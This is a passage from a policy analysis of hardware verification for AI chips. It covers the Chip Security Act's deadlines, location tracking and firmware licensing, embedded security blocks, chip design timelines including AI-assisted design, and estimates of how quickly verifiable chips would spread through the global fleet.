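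Nvidia's rollout has since provided strong evidence that tracking is feasible when owners cooperate. It is still unknown whether tracking is reliable against owners who don't cooperate, so "untested" remains partly fair.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none on March 26, 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) found that the committee's version extended the main deadline from 180 days to one year, and she suspected industry pressure.

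Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga drafted for this purpose in June, sets deadlines of 210 days for a report to Congress, 270 days for draft rules and one year for final rules. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate's version included the act by November.

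Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December, House and Senate leaders and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to put it in the final package with few changes. As of December 4, 2026, Congress had not released or passed the final text, which may differ from the June amendment in the table.

| Step | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 | Latest date under the amendment, if enacted in December 2026 |
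|---|---|---|---|
| Exported chips need a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Companies report suspected diversion or tampering | 180 days | 1 year, if Commerce decides to require it | December 2027 |
| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Exported chips need the stronger mechanisms | Up to 2 years after the assessment | Up to 2 years after the assessment, if Commerce decides to require it | December 2030 |

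Commerce could act before these deadlines, but they show how much time a law can add to deploying software that took Nvidia months to release. The requirement also applies only when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so chips already in foreign data centers can stay as they are unless they change hands. The law alone might cover very few chips on the day of the deadline.

It might also not lead to any tracking by the chips themselves, because the amendment lets Commerce choose among periodic on-site audits, sworn statements from reliable companies, pings from landmark servers and other methods. (The bill calls the statements "attestations", but companies make them, not chips.) Foster's colleagues may well prefer pings. According to Infobae, MIT Technology Review considers pings the hardest option to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research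 group at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that they were the cheapest.

Audits could also work if inspectors arrive without warning. Rehman objects that "periodic" visits would be enough under the text, and an owner who knows the date can move chips before the inspectors come.

The amendment is a poor fit for a compute agreement in other ways. It does not apply to chips in the United States. It also does not direct Commerce to require location mechanisms that need physical changes to hardware, or anything that could hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch.

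The 2025 Senate bill directed Commerce to study "workload verification methods", which come much closer to what a treaty would need. The June amendment no longer mentions them, but it still directs Commerce to study protection against tampering and allows for any other method that prevents unauthorized use.

The planned workload is also modest. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version of the bill would require the equivalent of ten full-time employees at the Commerce Department and cost $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Ten people can write rules and process licenses, but an agreement that depends on inspections would need far more.

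### Licenses that the chip checks for itself

Unlike location verification, firmware-based licensing would let an authority control whether a chip keeps running. The authority issues a digital license that permits a particular chip to run for a set time or number of operations. The firmware checks the signature on the license and counts down what remains. When the license runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner loads a new one. In the offline version Petrie proposed, the owner can deliver the license as a file, so the chip doesn't need a connection to the authority.

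Getting a license check onto chips in service and keeping it there is harder than writing the software. Few owners would willingly install an update that lets someone else stop their chips, and those who did might try to go back to an older version without the check, so the firmware has to block downgrades. Licensing is much easier to apply to future sales, because a manufacturer can ship new chips with the check already active. Licensing also requires the counter and the license check to resist tampering by an owner with physical access to the chip, and existing chips are weak at this.

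Licensing has made less political progress than tracking. In August 2025, Nvidia said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", arguing that such features would give hackers a way in (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). Foster still plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licenses to operate advanced processors, and each chip would check its license before connecting.

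The problem is worse between rival states, because whichever state issues the licenses could shut down the other's data centers by refusing to renew their licenses. Requiring both states to approve each license would not remove this power, since either could still refuse.

### Why China would not trust an American tracking tool

China's government has already reacted to much weaker measures. In 2025 its top cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about whether location features could act as backdoors that give the United States access to secure systems. Nvidia denied it. Delay-based verification does not need a backdoor, because the chip only has to sign a random number, and the reply contains nothing about the data the chip is processing. But China would have to trust Nvidia that the firmware does nothing else, because the published source code covers the agent on the server but not the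 chip's firmware.

The United States would want China to accept this risk, and China would want proof about American chips in return, which Nvidia's tool can't easily provide either. Nvidia is under American jurisdiction, signs the firmware and certifies the keys. If it kept copies of some keys, a device at a declared site could sign replies on behalf of chips in a hidden cluster. Nvidia could also leave chips off the register. There is no evidence that it does any of this, but China could not rule it out by checking signed replies. The tool also can't verify chips from Huawei or other Chinese designers, because they do not carry Nvidia's keys.

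Exports are simpler because the seller and the verifier are on the same side. The US government can trust American landmark servers and an American company's keys, and it only has to worry about the buyer. For a compute agreement, both states would need some control over the landmark servers, a way to examine the firmware, and inspections to confirm that the device answering a challenge is the registered chip. Software can reduce the number of inspections but can't replace them unless both sides trust the hardware that signs the reports.

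Some of the records could still be useful. Rehman wants the Commerce Department to keep a list of where every exported chip is and who uses it, partly because a future treaty could draw on it. The texts of 2025 and 2026 allow Commerce to keep such a list but do not require it. A list started in 2027 would give American verifiers a better count of chips in third countries, where Chinese companies rent computing power, but it would not show what those companies run on the chips. Commerce had to issue separate rules on remote access, which took effect in November 2026, because a company can use a chip without moving it.

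## How long does it take to put a verification feature into a new chip?

Chips with a new circuit ship in volume at least two years after the decision to add it, and later if a rival state has to trust the circuit. Software can only use circuits that a chip already has, so adding a tamper-resistant usage counter or a stronger license check requires a new chip. If Nvidia had agreed in December 2026 to add such a circuit, it would probably not have been ready for the first chips of the company's 2028 generation.

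### From design to shipment

Engineers begin with the architecture, deciding what the chip will do and how its main parts fit together. For a usage counter, they would choose which operations it counts, where it stores the totals and which key signs them. Logic designers then describe the circuits in code.

The next step is functional verification, which means looking for bugs in the design, not checking whether a state complies with an agreement. Engineers run the code in simulation and compare its behavior with the architecture's specification. They look especially hard for bugs that appear only in rare cases, because they can't patch a circuit after the factory has made it.

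In physical design, engineers turn the code into a layout of transistors and wires. Every signal must reach its destination before the next tick of the chip's clock. If one arrives late, engineers move or rewrite circuits and repeat some of the earlier tests. They then send the finished layout to the factory, a step called tape-out. The factory makes a set of masks, which are stencils used to project the pattern onto silicon wafers.

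The factory then builds the chip layer by layer. A packaging plant cuts the wafers into dies (the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits) and mounts them alongside memory. Engineers test the first samples with real software and at different voltages and temperatures. Once production starts, the manufacturer screens every unit for defects.

*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) puts the time to bring a leading-edge chip to market at 18 to 36 months and the cost at well over $400 million. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) gives the same range for reaching tape-out, which would put shipment several months later. Both papers present the range as common knowledge rather than as a measurement.

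Fabrication takes about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, according to a 2021 account by the Semiconductor Industry Association cited in Wang (2026), *Between Spark and Silicon*. For the other stages, Wang gives only assumed shares of a project's total time, to illustrate a calculation. The table applies those shares to a project that takes 30 months from the first specification to a tested chip.

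| Stage | Published evidence | Months, using Wang's assumed shares |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and logic design | Part of the 18 to 36 months | 4.5 |
| Functional verification and debugging | Often over half of total spending | 10.5 |
| Physical design and checks, ending in tape-out | Part of the 18 to 36 months | 6 |
| Fabrication, packaging and production testing | 14 to 20 weeks for advanced fabrication | 6 |
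| Testing of the first chips | No reliable public figure | 3 |

These months fit the published figures reasonably well. Tape-out comes after 21 months, and the six months for manufacture leave roughly six weeks to three months for packaging and production testing. The split is only illustrative, and in practice the stages overlap.

### When the first version fails

According to Wang, the Wilson Research Group's 2024 industry survey found that 75 percent of chip projects ran late and only 14 percent achieved first-silicon success, meaning the first version back from the factory was good enough to produce. The others needed at least one respin, in which engineers fix the design and the factory makes new masks and fabricates the chip again. Krishna and colleagues estimate that one mask set for TSMC's N2 process costs more than $30 million. The new fabrication run alone adds 14 to 20 weeks.

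These percentages don't give the odds for Nvidia. The respondents reported their own results, a vendor sponsored the survey, and the projects covered many kinds of chips. Nvidia has more money and experience than most of the companies involved. If a respin costs six months, the survey's failure rate implies an average delay of about

0.86 × 6 ≈ 5 months,

while a company that needs a respin one time in four would lose an average of a month and a half. Either way, a government that plans around the shortest schedule is assuming that nothing goes wrong.

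A verification feature can also fail on a chip that otherwise works. Unless the law forbids it, the manufacturer could then ship the chip on time with the feature switched off and promise to fix it in the next version. That would be tempting because waiting for a fix would delay sales, and Nvidia's latest platform brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments.

### Which Nvidia generation could still change?

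The time depends on which part of the product has to change. According to an informal 2026 estimate based on conversations with semiconductor companies, changing the die takes more than two years, adding a microcontroller (a small, simple processor) to the circuit board takes a few months, and changing the firmware takes one to two months. The estimate uses Nvidia as the example but should apply more widely, because most leading chip designers depend on the same manufacturer, TSMC.

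It is too late to change the die of Rubin, Nvidia's current generation. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia presented Rubin in January 2026 and made its first production shipments in the quarter that ended on October 25. Those six to ten months leave out most of the design work. Nvidia's engineers must have nearly finished the design by January, because fabrication, packaging and testing would still take months.

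Feynman, the next generation, is due in 2028. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that the company's roadmap was on track, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). If Feynman follows Rubin's calendar, production shipments will begin between August and October 2028. If fabrication takes 20 weeks and packaging and testing take two months, tape-out would have to happen between January and March of that year.

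That leaves 13 to 15 months from December 2026 for work that takes 21 months in the illustration above. Nvidia has presumably settled much of the architecture already. A small, finished security circuit might still fit, but nobody has one that both the United States and China have vetted.

A change to the die would more likely reach a later version of Feynman or the generation after it. Judging by its last two generation changes, Nvidia releases a new generation about every two years, so the one after Feynman would probably arrive around 2030.

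| Change decided in December 2026 | Estimated time | Earliest date | What it could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 1–2 months | January or February 2027 | Rubin chips now shipping, and older chips with suitable security features |
| Microcontroller added to the board | A few months | Spring or summer 2027 | Rubin boards made after that, and Feynman boards |
| New circuit on the die | More than 2 years | 2029 | Later versions of Feynman at best; more likely its successor |

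Other chips on the roadmap offer few better chances to add a verification circuit. Nvidia announced Rubin HPC, a version of Rubin for scientific computing, in November 2026 and expects to release it in 2028. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026) infers from the number of processing cores that the chip probably joins four dies in one package, as the planned Rubin Ultra does. If Nvidia reuses Rubin dies, designers can't add a circuit despite the later release date.

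Chipmakers also change their roadmaps. Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX chip in 2025, then left it out of its main 2026 conference. Hardwareluxx's *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7* (2026) reports an analyst's claim that the chip will appear in early 2027 with a different type of memory, which would probably require a completely new chip design. If the analyst is right, engineers must have started that design long before the report.

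Kyber, a new rack for Nvidia's chips, is also rumored to have slipped from 2027 to 2028. Nvidia said its roadmap was intact but did not address the rumors (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). A delay to Feynman would give engineers more time to add a verification feature, but states would also wait longer for the chips.

Changing the board looks much faster than changing the chip. One proposal is to add a microcontroller that takes a digital fingerprint of each set of weights sent to the chip. Many thousands of different fingerprints would suggest training, because inference reuses the same weights. This method would miss training if the chip updated the weights in its own memory without sending them across the board.

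The estimate of "a few months" also applies only to simple additions. Changing the memory configuration could take much longer, because memory is scarce and Nvidia orders it years ahead. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, mainly because of multiyear memory deals. A state that owns the chips could also unsolder a microcontroller added to the board, so the board would need an enclosure or regular inspections before others could rely on it as evidence.

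### Embedded security blocks

James Petrie's detailed proposal in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* would change the die by spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across each AI chip. Each block controls a simple but essential circuit, such as one that adds numbers or routes data, and stops it when the block's usage allowance runs out.

The licenses work much like those in the firmware scheme from the last section, but each block checks its own licenses. An authorizer, such as a regulator or an international body, signs each license for a random number that the block has just generated, so the owner can't reuse an old license. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so the owner can't get extra use by restarting it. Because the authorizer knows how much use it has licensed, the scheme would also give a verifier an upper limit on how much work each chip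 did, but it wouldn't show what the work was for.

The firmware scheme relies on one check, and an attacker who gets past it controls the chip. With security blocks, the attacker has to disable most of the thousands of checks without damaging the circuits next to them. The blocks also hold only a public key, so there is no secret to steal from the chip.

They would take up little room. Engineers have built the signature circuit with fewer than 9,000 logic gates, or about 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie rounds this up to 40,000 for the whole block. On an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, 10,000 blocks would account for

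10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.005,

or 0.5 percent. The sum is correct, although it counts transistors rather than area, and the circuits that carry licenses to the blocks need some space too. Even at twice the size, the blocks would use only about one percent of the chip.

Petrie points out that designers routinely add circuits from other companies to their chips, so security blocks would need no new manufacturing method. The proposal is therefore feasible, but it could still take a long time. Wang warns that a small change can force engineers to repeat a lot of work, because one altered line of code can upset the timing of a large part of a chip if it affects a widely used signal. Security blocks would sit in data paths all over the chip. Putting them where signals have time to spare, as Petrie suggests, would help, but engineers would still have to check the timing of the whole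 layout.

Designers would also need to test what happens when a license expires in the middle of a job or a block rejects a valid license, since a faulty block could stop a working chip. Petrie wants an audit of the layout to confirm that no path through the chip avoids the blocks. The audit can't finish until the layout is nearly final. He also recommends several types of block with different cryptography, so that one mathematical breakthrough wouldn't defeat them all, and each type would need its own design and tests.

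The states would have to agree before tape-out on who holds the authorizer's private key, because Petrie would build the matching public key into the circuit itself to prevent tampering. If they changed their minds later, the factory would need new masks, and the chips it had already made would remain under the old authorizer's control.

### What rival states would have to check

A company can decide for itself when its chip is secure enough to sell, but under a compute agreement the other state must also be convinced, and it will suspect the designer, the factory and the packaging plant. Baker and colleagues think engineers need to develop openly published designs for secure startup, confidential computing and tamper-proofing, which chipmakers then have to adopt in their leading products. Verifiers also need a way to scan a finished chip and confirm that its layout matches the published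 code. Baker and colleagues treat all of this as unfinished research, so any estimate of how long it will take is a guess.

OpenTitan, an open design for a security chip, gives a rough idea of the pace. Google and its partners announced it in November 2019, and fabrication of production chips began in early 2025, more than five years later. The partners had to build designs and tests that later projects can reuse, so a second effort should go faster. But a verification feature could also take longer, because OpenTitan's partners were cooperating and did not have to fit their design into the world's most advanced AI chips.

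Some vetting can happen during ordinary development. Experts from both states can review published code while engineers work on the layout, but nobody can inspect a finished chip until the factory delivers one.

Petrie suggests taking apart and imaging a random sample of chips to look for hidden changes. If someone altered the masks, every chip made from them has the change, and a few samples are enough as long as the images reveal it. If someone altered only certain batches, inspectors need samples from each batch for as long as production continues. By the calculation in the first section, they would have to examine about 300 chips for a 95 percent chance of catching a change that affects one percent of the chips.

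Nvidia's Feynman chips could be harder to inspect than earlier generations. DonanımHaber's *Nvidia durmuyor* reports that Nvidia will stack several dies, which would give inspectors more layers to separate and compare. *Intel Foundry Securing Packaging & Wafer Deal With NVIDIA* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that Intel may make some of the wafers and do some of the packaging, in which case inspectors would have to follow production at both Intel and TSMC. Nvidia has not confirmed either report.

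Red-teaming, in which hired attackers try to defeat the feature, also requires real chips to cover physical attacks. Suppose the first chips with a new circuit arrive in December 2028, attackers spend six months on them, and they find one serious flaw. If engineers need three months to correct it and the factory needs five to make the new version, corrected chips arrive in February 2030. This is fairly optimistic, because it assumes only one serious flaw and no further round of attacks.

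Huawei and other Chinese designers would need to go through a similar process to add an equivalent feature to their own chips, and American inspectors would need access to their designs and products. Observer reports that Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of its older Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended in October, but that its forecast for the next quarter assumes no data-center computing revenue from the country. If that continues, a feature built into Feynman would cover few chips in China.

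The two countries could share the published code, but each manufacturer would have to adapt it to its own process and repeat the physical design. The manufacturers could do this work in parallel, but neither state is likely to rely on the agreement before the other's chips are ready, so the delay would be the longer of the two schedules.

### Can AI shorten the work?

AI systems can already do parts of chip design in hours. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna and colleagues gave an AI agent from their company, Verkor, a 219-word list of requirements for a small processor. In 12 hours, without human help, the agent wrote the code, tested it against a standard simulator and produced a complete layout. In analysis, the design ran at 1.48 gigahertz, slightly below the target of 1.6, and performed roughly as well as a low-end laptop processor from 2011. The layout was based on an academic model of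 a manufacturing process, and the project did not produce a working chip.

A newer version of the agent, using AI models released in April 2026, spent 80 hours on an accelerator that compresses the working memory of language models and does part of their computation. It fitted the design, which has more than 5,000 arithmetic units, onto an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The simulation servers were limited, so the agent could test the whole system only on very short inputs. It found and corrected a serious error in one of its own arithmetic circuits.

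Two smaller tests are closer to what a verification feature would require. The agent added a new function to an existing network switch in roughly four hours, about a third of the time it had needed for the processor, although its users gave it very detailed instructions. It also built an encryption circuit for both an FPGA and a simulated 7-nanometer process, and chose a different internal structure for each. An American and a Chinese manufacturer would have to make the same kind of adaptation if they shared a security design.

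Krishna and colleagues expect that teams with such tools will reach tape-out on the most complex chips in three to six months. If fabrication and testing then took nine months, as in the earlier table, a chip would be ready 12 to 15 months after the decision, soon enough for Feynman. But this is a forecast by the tool's developers, and their published designs are far smaller than an AI chip. They say experienced architects must still guide the agent on complex designs.

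Wang is more cautious. For a custom chip taken all the way to a tested die, three hypothetical scenarios for 2027 to 2031 save 14, 32 or 50 percent of the total time. Applied to the same 30-month project, they give:

| Scenario | Design and verification, in months | Fabrication and testing, in months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speedup | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| Conservative | 17 | 9 | 26 |
| Central | 12 | 8 | 20 |
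| Stretch | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |

The design figures include about a month of extra work to manage and check the evidence that AI tools produce. Wang did not base the speedup estimates on completed projects, so the scenarios only show which stages limit the total. Even if design took no time, this project would still need about nine months unless the later stages also got faster.

Fabrication has the least room to improve, and in Wang's scenarios it gets zero to nine percent shorter. Nvidia, TSMC and Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, have reported speeding up some mask calculations by 40 to 60 times, but wafers still have to go through the factory's machines one step at a time. AI could also help engineers choose tests and analyze failures in the first chips, and in the scenarios this testing stage gets five to 33 percent shorter.

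AI agents might save the most time by preventing respins, or repeat rounds of fabrication to fix a faulty design. Another month of searching for bugs before tape-out would be well worth the delay if it prevented a respin, but the agent would have to find mistakes that engineers would have missed. Wang warns that when one AI system writes a circuit and another tests it, both may misread the requirements in the same way, particularly if they were trained on similar data.

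AI would probably speed up mutual vetting less than design. Krishna and colleagues found that human review was already the main bottleneck for their agent, and a compute agreement would add reviewers from two governments that don't trust each other. Each state could use its own AI to search the published design for flaws, which might cut months of reading to days. Officials would still have to decide whether to rely on the result for their security, and a state that fears a backdoor has good reason not to trust the findings of its rival's AI.

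## How fast would verifiable chips fill the data centers?

If every new AI chip carried verification hardware from a certain date, verifiable chips would supply 90 percent of the world's AI computing power about two and a half years later, because total computing power would grow so fast at the 2026 rate. But the older chips would stay in service, and there would be enough of them for thousands of banned training runs.

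### The installed fleet

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips, based on counts by Epoch AI. Of these, 15.7 million belong to companies that Epoch could name, 1.12 million to owners in China, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch had traced only 15 percent of the chips to specific facilities.

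The figure of 20.2 million almost certainly measures computing power in H100-equivalents rather than the number of chips. Epoch AI's shipment table lists about three million physical chips of the types sold to or made in China, but their combined computing power equals that of only 1.1 million H100s, which matches the Chinese figure above. A chip's H100-equivalent is its peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by the H100's, and a B200 counts as about 2.5.

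The count seems to be for the end of 2025. Shipments in the table add up to 6.9 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2024 and 16.5 million by September 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025.

Newer data suggest growth has since slowed a little. In late 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Companies added about 13.3 million H100-equivalents in 2025. If they added 2.5 times as much in 2026, the fleet would reach roughly 53 million by the end of the year, although nobody has published a count that recent.

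The fleet therefore grew by a factor of 2.9 in 2025 and about 2.6 in 2026. If additions keep growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, the whole fleet's growth will settle at the same rate, so 2.5 is the best single figure to use. In 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected slightly slower growth, by a factor of 2.25 a year, reaching 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone has about a quarter of the world total, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts its holdings at five million H100-equivalents. These figures don't show where the chips are, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total.

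Chip lifespans are less certain. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a likely service life of three to six years. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* doesn't subtract retired chips from the total, but this makes little difference so far because about 92 percent of the computing power at the end of 2025 had shipped in the previous two years.

### How coverage grows

Suppose the fleet has computing power F on the cutover date, when all new chips start to comply. It grows by a factor G each year, and no chips retire. After t years the fleet has power F × G^t, and the old chips still account for F of it. Coverage is therefore

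1 − F ÷ (F × G^t) = 1 − G^(−t).

To find how long it takes to reach a coverage c, rearrange this to

t = ln(1/(1 − c)) ÷ ln G.

| Yearly growth (G) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Years to 90% | Years to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.65 | 39% | 63% | 78% | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 88% | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 2.5 (current pace) | 60% | 84% | 94% | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 67% | 89% | 96% | 2.1 | 4.2 |

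The first row uses the growth rate that *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* assumes. Actual growth has been much faster, so new chips would probably spread faster than the post estimates.

The formula assumes that manufacturers switch all their sales to verifiable chips at once. That would require a law or a treaty, because manufacturers sell old and new designs side by side. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's Blackwell chips went from about a third of its data-center revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2025 to nearly 70 percent of its computing revenue in the next quarter. Yet Nvidia was still selling the older Hopper chips late that year. Chips can also take weeks or months to start running after delivery.

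Every major manufacturer would have to take part, too. If only a share s of new computing power complies, coverage is s × (1 − G^(−t)) and can never exceed s. Nvidia's chips supply a little over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power. With s at 0.6 and G at 2.5, coverage would reach 50 percent after two years and then level off below 60 percent.

A world average could also be very misleading in an agreement between the United States and China. Chinese owners hold only about 5.5 percent of the computing power in Epoch AI's count, so verifiers could report 94 percent coverage without covering any Chinese-owned chips. Each state's fleet needs its own calculation. In Epoch AI's table, computing power shipped to Chinese buyers grew about 2.3 times in 2025. At that rate, China's fleet would reach 90 percent coverage 2.8 years after all its suppliers, Chinese and foreign, began shipping verifiable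 chips.

Coverage rises more slowly when measured by number of chips rather than by computing power. In the third quarter of 2025, companies shipped 20 percent more AI chips than a year earlier, but those chips had nearly three times the computing power. By then the table listed about 19 million physical chips, and companies were adding 2.7 million a quarter. If all new chips had complied from that point, they would have made up only 36 percent of the fleet after a year, so an inspector who picked chips at random would still have drawn mostly old ones.

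### What if the fleet stopped growing?

An agreement might freeze total computing power and allow new chips only as replacements for old ones. Growth would then no longer shrink the old chips' share of the total, but factories could still make enough new chips to replace them quickly.

If the fleet has power F today and grew by a factor G over the last year, it had F/G a year ago. Factories therefore produced F − F/G in that year. At the same rate, replacing everything takes

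F ÷ (F − F/G) = G/(G − 1) years.

For G = 2, half of the fleet is less than a year old, so replacing the whole fleet takes two years. It takes 1.7 years for G = 2.5 and 1.5 years for G = 3. Coverage rises in a straight line, so at the current pace it would reach 90 percent after a year and a half, a year sooner than in a growing fleet. It would then reach 100 percent, which a growing fleet does only if its old chips leave service.

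This calculation assumes that factories can switch their whole output to the new design immediately, and that owners give up an old chip for each new one. Production caps, which Koopmanschap and Barten found in two of the eight proposals for AI agreements they reviewed, would also slow the replacement. A cap that halved the factories' output would double the time needed to replace the fleet.

### The chips that remain

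Coverage rises in a growing fleet only because the total gets bigger. If the cutover came at the end of 2026, coverage would be 94 percent three years later, but all 53 million H100-equivalents from before the cutover would still be there. They could supply about 5,300 clusters of 10,000 chips, each large enough for the banned training run in the first section.

Waiting for a new circuit on the chip would leave much more computing power uncovered, because the circuit could arrive in 2029 at the earliest, as the last section explained. If the fleet keeps growing 2.5 times a year until the end of 2028, there will be more than 330 million H100-equivalents without it. The percentage covered would rise exactly as it would after an earlier cutover, so a government that tracked only that percentage would not notice that the delay had left six times as much computing power uncovered.

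Retirement would eventually remove these chips. If every chip leaves service after L years and additions have grown steadily, coverage becomes

(1 − G^(−t)) ÷ (1 − G^(−L)).

With G = 2.5 and a service life of four years, coverage is 62 percent after one year and 86 percent after two. This is only slightly higher than without retirement, because most chips are still too new to retire. Retirement matters much more for the last few percent. Coverage reaches 99 percent after 2.9 years if chips last three years, and after 4.7 years if they last six.

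But a chip that leaves a large company's data center may still be used elsewhere. The company may sell it because newer chips are cheaper to run, and a state preparing a secret training run may not care much about cost. Resale would move chips from the owners who are easiest to monitor to those who are hardest. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips already have no known owner. They also think satellites can reliably find sites above 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. A buyer who spread the chips over several buildings might therefore escape notice.

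*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) calls for the international register of powerful chips to include those that lack the new hardware, partly to prevent stockpiling. A state that knew the cutover date could buy large numbers of the older chips beforehand. Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of unregistered computing power would probably remain, but think the system could still govern the most powerful models.

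A shortage of electricity might lead owners to replace old chips sooner. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 each year while their power needs doubled. Without new power, better efficiency alone would increase performance by a factor of only about 1.25 each year. Owners would then have a good reason to replace old chips, since a B200 does roughly 1.5 times as much computing per watt of rated power as an H100, and 2.7 times as much as the older A100. Installing new chips would mean removing old ones, as in a frozen fleet. But some of the displaced chips would probably go to places with spare electricity.

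Governments could also buy the old chips and destroy them. At Epoch AI's assumed purchase prices, the chips shipped by September 2025 had cost about $285 billion, excluding servers and buildings. A year earlier the total was about $115 billion, so waiting a year would have made buying all the chips about two and a half times as expensive. Used chips should be cheaper, but owners would also want compensation for lost business.

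Buying only the 3.36 million H100-equivalents outside the big companies and China would cost less, roughly $58 billion at the average price of about $17,000 each. But this group includes the chips whose owners are unknown, and a government hiding a cluster would not sell, even if honest small cloud companies did.

Switching old chips off is cheaper than destroying them. In the regime Koopmanschap and Barten describe, inspectors bring declared chips into monitored facilities and continuously check that any chips whose work they can't verify stay powered down. If production keeps growing at the current pace, total computing power doubles in about nine months (G^t = 2), and the new chips then match the entire old fleet. States could let the old chips run for those nine months, then switch them all off and still have as much computing power as on the cutover date. But companies would lose half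 of what they had by then and would surely resist. The owner could also expel the inspectors and switch the chips back on, which would be impossible if the chips had been destroyed.

### Starting with the largest sites

Verifiers can prioritize some old chips over others. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites by September 2026 and estimated that they held 44 percent of the world's AI computing power, up from the earlier 15 percent partly because Epoch had expanded its research. Inspectors who began with those sites could cover nearly half of this computing power if they had a way to check the chips already there, which the next section discusses.

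The five largest sites in Epoch AI's data hold about 4.4 million H100-equivalents, or roughly eight percent of the fleet projected for the end of 2026. The other sites would be harder to cover, because most must be far smaller and there is no public list of them all. Working through owners would be faster at first than going site by site, because rules for five American companies would reach 71 percent of the world's AI computing power. Neither approach would find a site its owner had kept secret.

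Outside estimates of a known site can also be quite wrong. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lowered its estimate for a Huawei data center in Wuhu from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000 and changed the types of chips it listed there. The difference of 44,000 is more than enough for the banned run in the example. Inspectors can use satellite images and permits to decide where to go, but someone still has to count the chips.

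The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If this continues, most of the largest data centers a few years after the cutover will be new buildings full of verifiable chips. The old chips will be in older, smaller sites, which will make them harder to use for a very large training run unless developers learn to train efficiently across many locations.

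### Do the published deployment times hold up?

The formula makes it possible to test the deployment times in the published estimates:

| Estimate | Time for chips to spread | Coverage at G = 2 | Coverage at G = 2.5 | Coverage at G = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari, citing CNAS | 4 years | 94% | 97% | 99% |
| Petrie and Aarne | 2.7–3.9 years | 85–93% | 92–97% | 95–99% |
| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* | 3–5 years | 88–97% | 94–99% | 96% to over 99% |
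| Scher and Thiergart (MIRI), slow case | 3 years, after 2 to make the chip | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Scher and Thiergart (MIRI), fast case | None, after 2 to make the chip | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Ansari attributes a figure of four years to CNAS. That is too long for an agreement that needs 90 percent coverage, which would take two and a half years at the current pace. It is about right for an agreement that needs 99 percent coverage, which would take between 2.9 and 4.7 years if chips retire on schedule and nobody resells them. Four years also leaves some room for a slow start to production and delays in installation.

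MIRI's slow case, which leaves three years for the chips to spread, is plausible. The two-year fast case leaves no time for that, because making the chip takes both years. Even if states froze the fleet and replaced it at the current rate of production, they would need about 3.7 years in total. If they switched off the old chips as soon as new ones had matched them, they would need about 2.75 years. Scher and Thiergart assume enough political will for such measures, but their two-year case also requires engineers to finish the chip much sooner than seems likely.

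All of these tests depend on how fast the fleet grows after the cutover, and growth in 2030 is hard to predict. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown since 2024, though they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Financing could also limit growth. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that investment by the five big American companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, although its later study of Anthropic suggested that financing was unlikely to stop growth soon.

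If growth fell to 65 percent a year, new chips would need 4.6 years to reach 90 percent coverage, nearly twice as long as at the current pace. But if the slowdown began before the cutover, there would also be fewer old chips at that point. If growth fell to 65 percent a year at the end of 2026, the fleet would reach about 145 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, instead of more than 330 million.

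## Can chips already installed be checked without replacing them?

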